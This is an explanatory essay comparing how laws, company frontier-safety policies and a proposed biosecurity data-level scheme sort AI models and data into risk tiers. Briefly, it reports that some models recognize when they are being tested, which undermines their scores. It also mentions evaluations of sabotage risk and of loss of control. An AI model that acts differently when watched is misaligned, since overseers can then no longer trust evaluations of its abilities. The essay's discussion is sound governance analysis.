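California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sorts developers by compute and company size. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer, and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), New York's RAISE Act has used the same two tests since it was amended in March 2026.

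Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law based on the other two, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The duties in the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, increase from one tier to the next.

| Illinois tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
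| **Large frontier developer** | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; file a disclosure statement; hire an independent auditor every year |

California has similar tiers but allows 15 days for most incident reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The firm considers the three laws similar enough to work as a national standard.

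These laws mostly collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. The states therefore let each large developer write its own capability thresholds.

The Illinois bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition describes the hazard almost directly, but lawmakers use it only to define what developers must assess and report, and still use training compute to determine which developers must do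 so.

The revenue test includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a small lab that belongs to a large technology company is in the higher tier. An independent start-up with little revenue is in the lower tier and would not have to publish a safety framework, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors and trained the most dangerous model in the world.

The states also add the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but the Illinois bill has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. This leaves some doubt about whether a company that slightly adapts someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

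### China grades the data

China's Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that could follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. A national standard from 2024 uses three grades:

- **Core data** concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. It has the strictest controls, and violations can bring fines of up to 10 million yuan.
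- **Important data** could endanger national security, the economy or public health and safety if it leaked. Ministries and regional governments list it in catalogues. Its holders must name someone responsible for security, assess the risks regularly and pass a government review before sending it abroad.
- **General data** is everything else, and needs only ordinary protection.

The grades are tiers, like US secrecy levels, but companies hold much of the data and have to identify what is important. Rules from 2024 removed some of the guesswork by requiring a company to treat data as important for the export review only if the authorities have told it to or have published a notice covering that data. For this review, data the authorities have not identified as important therefore starts in the lowest tier, unlike US nuclear data, which is secret by default.

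China's AI rules have adopted the idea of grading, but not these three grades. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require regulators to grade services by factors including the number of users, the power to influence public opinion and the importance of the data they process. The 2023 measures on generative AI also call for graded supervision. In practice, a service offered to the public needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm if it could shape public opinion or mobilize people. A non-binding national framework from 2025 proposed grading AI by its field of use, level of intelligence and scale. None of these rules classifies a model as "important" because it was trained on important data, although the data keeps its own protection.

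### Three systems under each law

The differences are easier to see with three invented systems, leaving aside other laws, such as those on discrimination and privacy:

- A company with $5 million in revenue sells a hiring tool that ranks applicants. Its model took 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train.
- A company with $2 billion in revenue offers the public a chatbot. Its model took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
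- A start-up sells a model that predicts how mutations change viruses. It took 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and produces only genetic sequences and scores.

| Law | Hiring tool | Large general model | Small biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles people | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Neither high-risk nor general-purpose |
| **California, New York and Illinois frontier laws** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
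| **China's AI rules** | Probably no security assessment | Security assessment and registration | Probably no security assessment |
| **China's data grades** | Applicants' data is probably general | Depends on the training data | Virus data may be important |

The EU and the states treat the hiring tool differently because they are trying to prevent different harms. The AI Act protects fundamental rights, so an unfair rejection matters, while the state frontier laws address mass casualties and enormous losses. Illinois and New York City regulate AI in hiring through separate laws.

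The large general model's provider would have to test for systemic risks in Europe but would not count as a frontier developer in California. If the provider used ten times as much compute, the model would exceed both compute cutoffs, and the provider's revenue would place the company in the states' higher tier. A start-up with $80 million in revenue and the same larger model would have all the EU's systemic-risk duties but only the lower tier's duties in the states. The EU eases some paperwork for smaller companies but does not put their models in a lower tier.

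The biology model is the most worrying case, because none of these AI laws puts it in a stricter tier. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and this model does a single job. Its compute is also only one ten-thousandth of the states' cutoff. China's data grades might apply to the virus sequences, but they mainly protect data against theft, misuse and export, so a company that holds the sequences lawfully could still train a dangerous model on them. All these laws miss some hazards that come from specialized knowledge instead of general ability.

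### How many systems fit the EU's classes?

The best-known count comes from appliedAI, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI. In 2023 it tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the planned AI Act.

| Result | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| **High-risk** | 18% |
| **Not high-risk** | 42% |
| **Unclear** | 40% |

One system might also have been illegal. Depending on how the unclear cases turned out, the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had estimated 5% to 15% when it proposed the law. The two figures are not directly comparable, because appliedAI chose its examples from different business functions rather than sampling all AI at random. Even so, it is striking that people who had studied the law could not classify 40% of the systems. Most of the doubt concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement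 and product safety.

Marc Hauer and colleagues did a similar exercise with AI products and projects listed on a German government-backed platform. Experts in computer science and law applied the 2021 first draft of the Act to these listings and found that it would regulate only about 30% of them. They often found it unclear whether a provision applied, and warned that the listings were not a representative sample. In a separate 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, about a third expected their own systems to be high-risk. The start-ups may have misunderstood the draft, but their answers matter because providers will be the first to classify their own systems.

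All three exercises came before lawmakers agreed on the final text, including the current exemption for Annex III systems. The exemption should move some systems out of the high-risk tier, but it also gives providers another question to answer, so the share of unclear cases could have risen or fallen. Later changes address two of the areas that caused trouble. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component, and the Commission's draft guidelines give examples of recruitment tools that are not high-risk. A new count using the final text would show whether these changes helped, and could still be done before the duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027.

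## How is an AI model placed in a capability tier?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own capability thresholds before the state frontier laws existed, and all three follow roughly the same steps. The company picks a hazard, describes an ability that would make it much worse, tests whether a new model has that ability, and adds safeguards if it does. Most of the difficulty is in the testing, because a model can fail a test and still have the ability.

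### Three company schemes

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in 2023, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) still uses the term ASL, but only to describe safeguards that the company already applies to existing models. Anthropic found a list of controls "overly rigid" for more capable future models, so it now describes the abilities that worry it and the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make. "ASL-3" still refers to a particular set of protections, but the policy has no list of controls for an ASL-4.

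OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each hazard it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. A committee of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require.

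Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but tested it more often and sped up work on safeguards. The framework lets the company raise an alert threshold if it decides a model is still far from the critical level.

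All three companies have a threshold for helping people make biological weapons.

| | Ability that crosses the threshold | Main tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Expert-level questions, and trials in which novices write plans with and without the model | ASL-3 protections, including filters on dangerous requests and stronger security |
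| **OpenAI (High)** | Giving novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats | Questions on virology and on fixing failed laboratory procedures | Security controls, and measures against misuse before release |
| **Google DeepMind** | Helping people with low to medium resources enough, in set scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early warning evaluations based on those scenarios | "Security level 2+", measures against misuse, and a safety case before release |

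A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The security level comes from a scale that the research organization RAND designed for protecting model weights, the parameter files needed to run a copy of the model.

These thresholds address much the same worry, but a model could cross one and not another. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what tools available in 2021 could provide, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind also considers what else is available, so it may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one release, but the duties attached to a tier can shrink when competitors release models with weaker safeguards.

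### How Claude Opus 4 reached the third level

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates these steps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let a new model stay at ASL-2 only if the company could show that the model was well below the threshold for weapons help. Otherwise, the company had to treat the model as having crossed it.

In one test, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times the internet-only average. The margins of error were wide, at 11 to 13 percentage points.

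Anthropic had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed it. On 22 May, it released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Anthropic's protections against misuse included classifiers, separate AI programs that read requests and answers as they appear and block those that would help with weapons. The company also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and exempted some vetted users from them. To prevent theft, it applied more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had eight days earlier excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard required it to stop.

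Putting a model in the right tier does not guarantee that its safeguards work. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then raised its estimate of the risk over that period, though only to "low".

### Which way to err when in doubt

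The 2025 rule is the reverse of the one for US secrets, which tells officials to choose the lower level when in doubt. Officials who choose the higher level anyway put most of the burden on other people, but Anthropic bore much of it itself, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists, who may then take their business elsewhere. Its caution is therefore better evidence of real concern than an official's "Secret" stamp. The law on nuclear data, which keeps the data secret until a reviewer clears it, is a closer parallel, but it covers a whole subject automatically, while Anthropic moved one model up after its test results came close to the threshold.

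OpenAI has made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. On 7 August 2026 it went a tier higher with Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model.

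A company can apply a higher tier as a precaution only if it knows what that tier requires. Anthropic had its classifiers ready before it needed them for Opus 4. By contrast, the 2025 paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI did not specify how it would respond to Critical capability.

Precaution also becomes less useful if companies can never rule anything out, because every new model then goes into the top tier and the tiers no longer distinguish between models. Toh and Jain's partial answer is that a regulator could provisionally place a system one tier higher if its developer had not yet shown that it was safe, and move it back once the developer supplied the evidence.

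### Why a low score proves little

Breaking into a practice network shows that a model can do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompts, given it poor tools or stopped too early, as happened in the hacking exercises that McFadyen and colleagues examined. Test results can therefore be stronger evidence for moving a model to a higher tier than for leaving it in its current one.

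The number of attempts matters a great deal. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. This helps an attacker only if the attacker can recognize a success. A hacker knows immediately whether a program has broken in, but someone with fifty recipes for a pathogen might have to try each one in a laboratory. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring for hacking than for biology.

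Even a score of zero leaves room for doubt. If a model fails all *n* tasks in a test, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 20 tasks this is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that an attacker would use the model exactly as the testers did, but a persistent attacker might do better.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for drawing out a model's full ability. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, but it considered the risk of substantially underestimating ability low. Google DeepMind tries to give models the tools and computing power that it expects attackers to use. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve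 companies and found that seven had policies that addressed elicitation.

Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect outsiders to work much harder than its own staff at speeding up AI development. It can therefore use its own progress, as well as tests, as evidence. This partly avoids the elicitation problem, but the evidence is available only after staff have started using the model.

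A test also stops being useful once models get nearly full marks, because they might be just above the threshold or far beyond it. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point. Some models also recognize when someone is testing them, which makes their scores harder to trust.

Companies then have to rely more on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and objected that a key finding about the model's ability was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic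 had nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

### One overall tier or one for each hazard

Suppose a model is excellent at hacking and poor at biology. A developer that grades the hazards separately can monitor hacking requests closely without blocking students' questions about viruses. If the developer must give the model one overall tier, the model's hacking ability determines how strictly the developer treats everything else.

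Anthropic's first policy applied levels to whole models. In October 2024 the company began attaching safeguards to particular abilities, and in 2025 it observed that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grade hazards separately, but Toh and Jain use four axes to place a model in one overall tier.

If a model's overall tier is the highest it reaches on any hazard, one false alarm can also raise the overall tier. If a developer tests a harmless model for five hazards, and each test has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. Separate tiers for each hazard produce the same false alarms, but each one triggers safeguards for only one hazard.

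Security is different because a thief who copies the weights gets all the model's abilities at once. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for a model that reaches its biology, hacking or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for one that substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate a research team's work. A model that reached the last of these thresholds would need level 4 even if it was weak at biology. It is probably best to grade hazards separately when choosing restrictions on use, and to guard the weights according to the highest grade.

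Separate tiers can still miss abilities that are dangerous in combination. A model just below two thresholds might be more dangerous than one just above a single threshold, but only the second would get extra safeguards. Automated AI research is an especially awkward case because it could very quickly lead to all the other dangerous abilities, which is partly why Anthropic tracks it.

Companies also track different hazards. Anthropic's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls this omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but accepts there is an argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model unusually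 good at changing people's minds could therefore reach a critical tier at Google, even though OpenAI's framework has no tier for that ability.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to threats that the company has named and can measure. OpenAI partly addresses this with research categories, such as long-range autonomy and nuclear threats, for which it is still developing tests. Those hazards have no High or Critical tier until it finishes the tests.

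### Are the thresholds too vague to apply?

A model's tier depends largely on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which the companies interpret themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for leaving out the details of its tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April 2026 version, supports the new lower tier but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

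Anthropic defended some of this flexibility in 2024, when it stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. This is a good argument for letting evaluators choose the tests, but it doesn't show how an outsider could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold.

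A more exact threshold does not always settle the matter either. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research crossed in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- The company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase.

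Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, which together make a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw a private version and calculated 1.97 from its figures. That is only 0.03 below two, a tiny margin for such an uncertain quantity, and someone also had to judge how much of the speedup came from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the researchers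 involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had found that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called that finding uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. It makes sense to count expectations because much of the research behind faster progress is over by the time that progress shows up in test scores.

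Outsiders cannot easily check such a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason may be legitimate, but readers must then trust the company and the few evaluators who saw the full evidence. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up.

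### From test scores to actual harm

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would only be a proxy for harm. In the Opus 4 trial, graders scored written plans, but making a pathogen also takes practical skill. The research group Active Site tested that skill in a trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting harmless versions of the work. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core series of steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show whether this was more than chance. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that a model can improve people's plans much more than their laboratory work.

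Companies can reply that a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Nobody can wait for enough biological attacks to learn which test scores predict them. This justifies acting on imperfect evidence, but it does not show that the thresholds are set at the right level.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, would have companies estimate harm more directly. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report on a meeting of experts that it convened. They recommend tracing the steps from a model's abilities to an injury, including who would misuse the model, how skilled those people are and what defenses they would face. In a simple case,

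expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from a success

If ten groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a success would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. A model that doubled every group's chance would add another 1,000, but far fewer if only a few vetted laboratories could use it. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. If the figures for the number of attempts and the chance of success were both ten times too low, the estimated toll would be a hundred times too low.

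### Proposals for a common scale

Caputo and colleagues would sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm. In their illustration, regulators might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance. They consider hacking a good place to start, because organizations already report attacks, and minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones. They would use written scenarios for hazards that can't sensibly be quantified, and capability thresholds where scenarios don't work either. Developers would repeat the classification from before training until after release.

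The Oxford approach would also let safeguards move a system into a lower tier, which the European Commission does not allow for models with systemic risk. Counting safeguards makes the tier reflect the actual danger more closely, but it gives a company a reason to overrate them. Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows that even an honest assessment can be wrong.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned US proposal, would have the federal government define the hazard levels. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies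 with full access to their models, so they could examine evidence that a company would not let an outside reviewer publish.

The proposal is based on two older scales. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into three hazard categories by how far the damage from an accident could spread, using the amount of radioactive material in each facility. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for germs that are more dangerous or harder to treat. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and scientists have studied most known germs for decades, but there is no comparably direct way to measure a model's ability to help with an attack, and developers change models every few months. The comparison is a good argument for having the government set the levels, but it offers little help with measuring capability. Six months is also a short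 time to agree on tests that the companies have spent years revising.

Toh and Jain's three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, mainly govern who may use a system. Their most distinctive test scores autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. A score of 3 or 4 pushes a system toward the top tier even if its other scores are lower, and a developer cannot avoid that tier by calling the system educational.

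| | What decides the tier | Who assigns or checks it | Effect of good safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Caputo and colleagues** | Expected harm, where someone can estimate it | Companies, with information from public bodies | Can lower the tier |
| ***A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*** | Hazard levels that federal agencies define | Federal examiners inside companies | Required at each level |
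| **Toh and Jain** | The highest result on four axes | An independent body | Can widen access within a tier |

One objection to all three is that a common scale could lock in bad measurements while the science is still young. Caputo and colleagues accept that the science cannot yet support an optimal scale, but argue that even an imperfect one could prevent serious harm and show where more research is needed. In its own policy, Anthropic also recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It recommends that countries align their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to have the weakest rules.

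## Can grading data and user access limit dangerous AI capabilities?

Capability evaluations require a model to test, but regulators could also act earlier by grading the data that developers train on. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes this for biology. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) rank data by how much an AI model could learn from it about dangerous pathogens. This is the most direct application of data classification to AI, because each tier is assigned to a dataset and determines who may access it.

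The proposal mainly concerns specialized models that learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text. Academics build many of these models and usually publish them for anyone to download and alter. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, explains in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that the group wanted to preserve this practice, so it looked for something to control other than the models. It chose data because the most worrying kinds are expensive and take laboratory skill to produce.

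### The five levels

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| **BDL-0** | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| **BDL-1** | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Registered users, with access logs and download limits |
| **BDL-2** | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity and a physical security key |
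| **BDL-3** | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose, working in a secure environment |
| **BDL-4** | Traits that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance, under the strictest monitoring |

Most sequence data, which records a virus's genetic code, is in BDL-1. The upper tiers consist largely of functional data, which links differences in that code to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data higher because cells and bodies are so complex that the code alone is a poor guide to a virus's behavior. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes the shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models, but warns that it may not last because automated laboratories are doing more of the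 work of producing this data.

Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay in BDL-0, and that the top levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories. Nobody keeps a count, and outsiders know especially little about what private companies produce. The scheme would apply only to new data, because nobody can take back a dataset that people have already downloaded.

The scheme also has less backing than news coverage suggested. More than 100 researchers met on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had drawn up early rules for genetic engineering. They endorsed data controls in general, but Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

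### What the scheme borrows from health data

The top two levels depend on trusted research environments, which health researchers already use. In England, OpenSAFELY lets researchers run code on patients' records without receiving the records themselves, and returns only results that have passed a check. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) also discuss how the scheme draws on genetic privacy rules and laboratory biosafety levels.

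Such controls could make some research easier. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a managed-access framework for American biological data, partly because the data now sits in separate systems that work badly together. A shared secure platform could give approved researchers more usable data than they have today.

But pathogen data is sensitive for a different reason than health data. A hospital has to protect individual records but can usually publish averages. With pathogens, the general patterns can be the hazard, and a trained model stores general patterns. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) report that one developer described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. Removing names makes a health dataset safer, but no similarly simple step makes a virus dataset safe while keeping what a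 model would learn from it.

For that reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would require researchers to keep the weights of any model trained on high-hazard data in the secure environment. Pannu adds that anyone who shares a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data must do so securely. The restriction would pass from the data to the model, which does not happen under China's data grades.

Researchers mostly use existing health platforms for statistics, so there is little experience of running large AI training jobs on them. Someone would have to pay for secure computers powerful enough to train models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a platform that small laboratories could use for a fee. Pannu thinks universities and research groups should build and run their own environments to government standards, because many researchers have been unhappy with government-run ones.

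### Does leaving data out limit a model?

Some developers have already voluntarily left data out of training. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed virus data, along with some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins, before training the open version of its protein model ESM3. The open version did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses than a version the company trained without these exclusions.

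Evo 2, a DNA model, learned from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Pannu, who worked on the project, says the model's performance on the excluded viruses was "effectively random". The developers did not train an unrestricted version for comparison, so ESM3 gives clearer evidence that excluding data makes the difference.

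*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most systematic test, in which models of five sizes were trained with and without viral proteins. Leaving those proteins out made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their other abilities. The gap between restricted and unrestricted models on viral tasks also widened as the models grew. In one test, moving from the smallest model to the largest improved the restricted models' scores on viral proteins by only 36% as much as it improved the unrestricted models' scores, compared with 99% on other proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

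When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of viruses, the loss was mostly limited to those families. This supports a central assumption of the BDL scheme, that a model needs data closely related to what it is supposed to learn. But they trained only one model of each kind, all with the same basic design, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in the largest model. They also measured how well the models make predictions about viruses, which is only a proxy for how much harm someone could do with the models. And they removed sequence data, so their results are better evidence for controlling BDL-1 data than for ranking functional data above it.

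The effects of excluding data can also be reversed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training partly restored what Evo 2 had lost, and Maiwald and colleagues found that it cheaply restored most of what their models had lost. Leaving data out therefore gives a downloadable model little lasting protection if the same data is freely available elsewhere. This is the strongest argument for controlling data at its source. It is also a reason not to expect too much of BDLs at first, because they would not restrict existing data.

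Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework would need revision if models could generalize well enough from large amounts of sequence data alone. Some models already make predictions about viruses from such data. The GDPR's special categories have the same weakness, since companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data.

Experts disagree about how much excluding pathogen data would limit a model's capabilities. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports doubts that it would do much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to keep needing large datasets to learn patterns. Experiments so far support the second view for protein models of moderate size. They cannot rule out that a much larger model, or one that combines several kinds of data,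 would make up for the missing data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders may also misjudge what a model can do if its developer has private data.

### The trouble with "reasonably anticipated"

Under US policies on risky biology, scientists must judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize this standard as vague and too dependent on local judgment. Yet their definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" something.

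A virologist may be able to predict what an experiment will do to a virus but know little about what an AI model could learn from the results. The second question may be harder, and its answer could change when someone releases a better model, even if the data stays the same.

The proposed tiers are meant as a first draft. Scientists and policymakers would turn them into technical documents that objectively define each level by listing the virus families, types of data and quantities that belong there. A researcher would then look up a dataset's tier instead of guessing what the data might teach a model. Similarly, HIPAA's list of identifiers is easier to apply consistently than an expert's judgment.

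This is a good answer, but it leaves the hardest work for later. The authors say that much remains to be done before the definitions are objective. Using a list of virus families would mean grading data partly by pathogen rather than by capability, and the list could miss a newly discovered virus. A quantity cutoff would need a provision for adding up small datasets, like the one in the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data.

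For now, each developer decides which data to leave out. Pannu told Axios that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers make their "best guess". Even an imperfect list would let developers leave out the same data.

### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the definitions and update them regularly. A new dataset would go through these steps:

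1. The lead researcher classifies the data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool that the Board provides.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, or a regional one, reviews the classification by a guaranteed deadline.
3. The Board, or a group of its members, reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment itself.
4. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can appeal to an independent body.

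The deadlines and appeals are a response to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH generally requires the scientists it funds to protect people's genetic data, and committees of NIH employees decide who else may use it. These committees can take months to consider a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, obscure, or intended to block unpopular lines of research. Appealing a decision is difficult or impossible.

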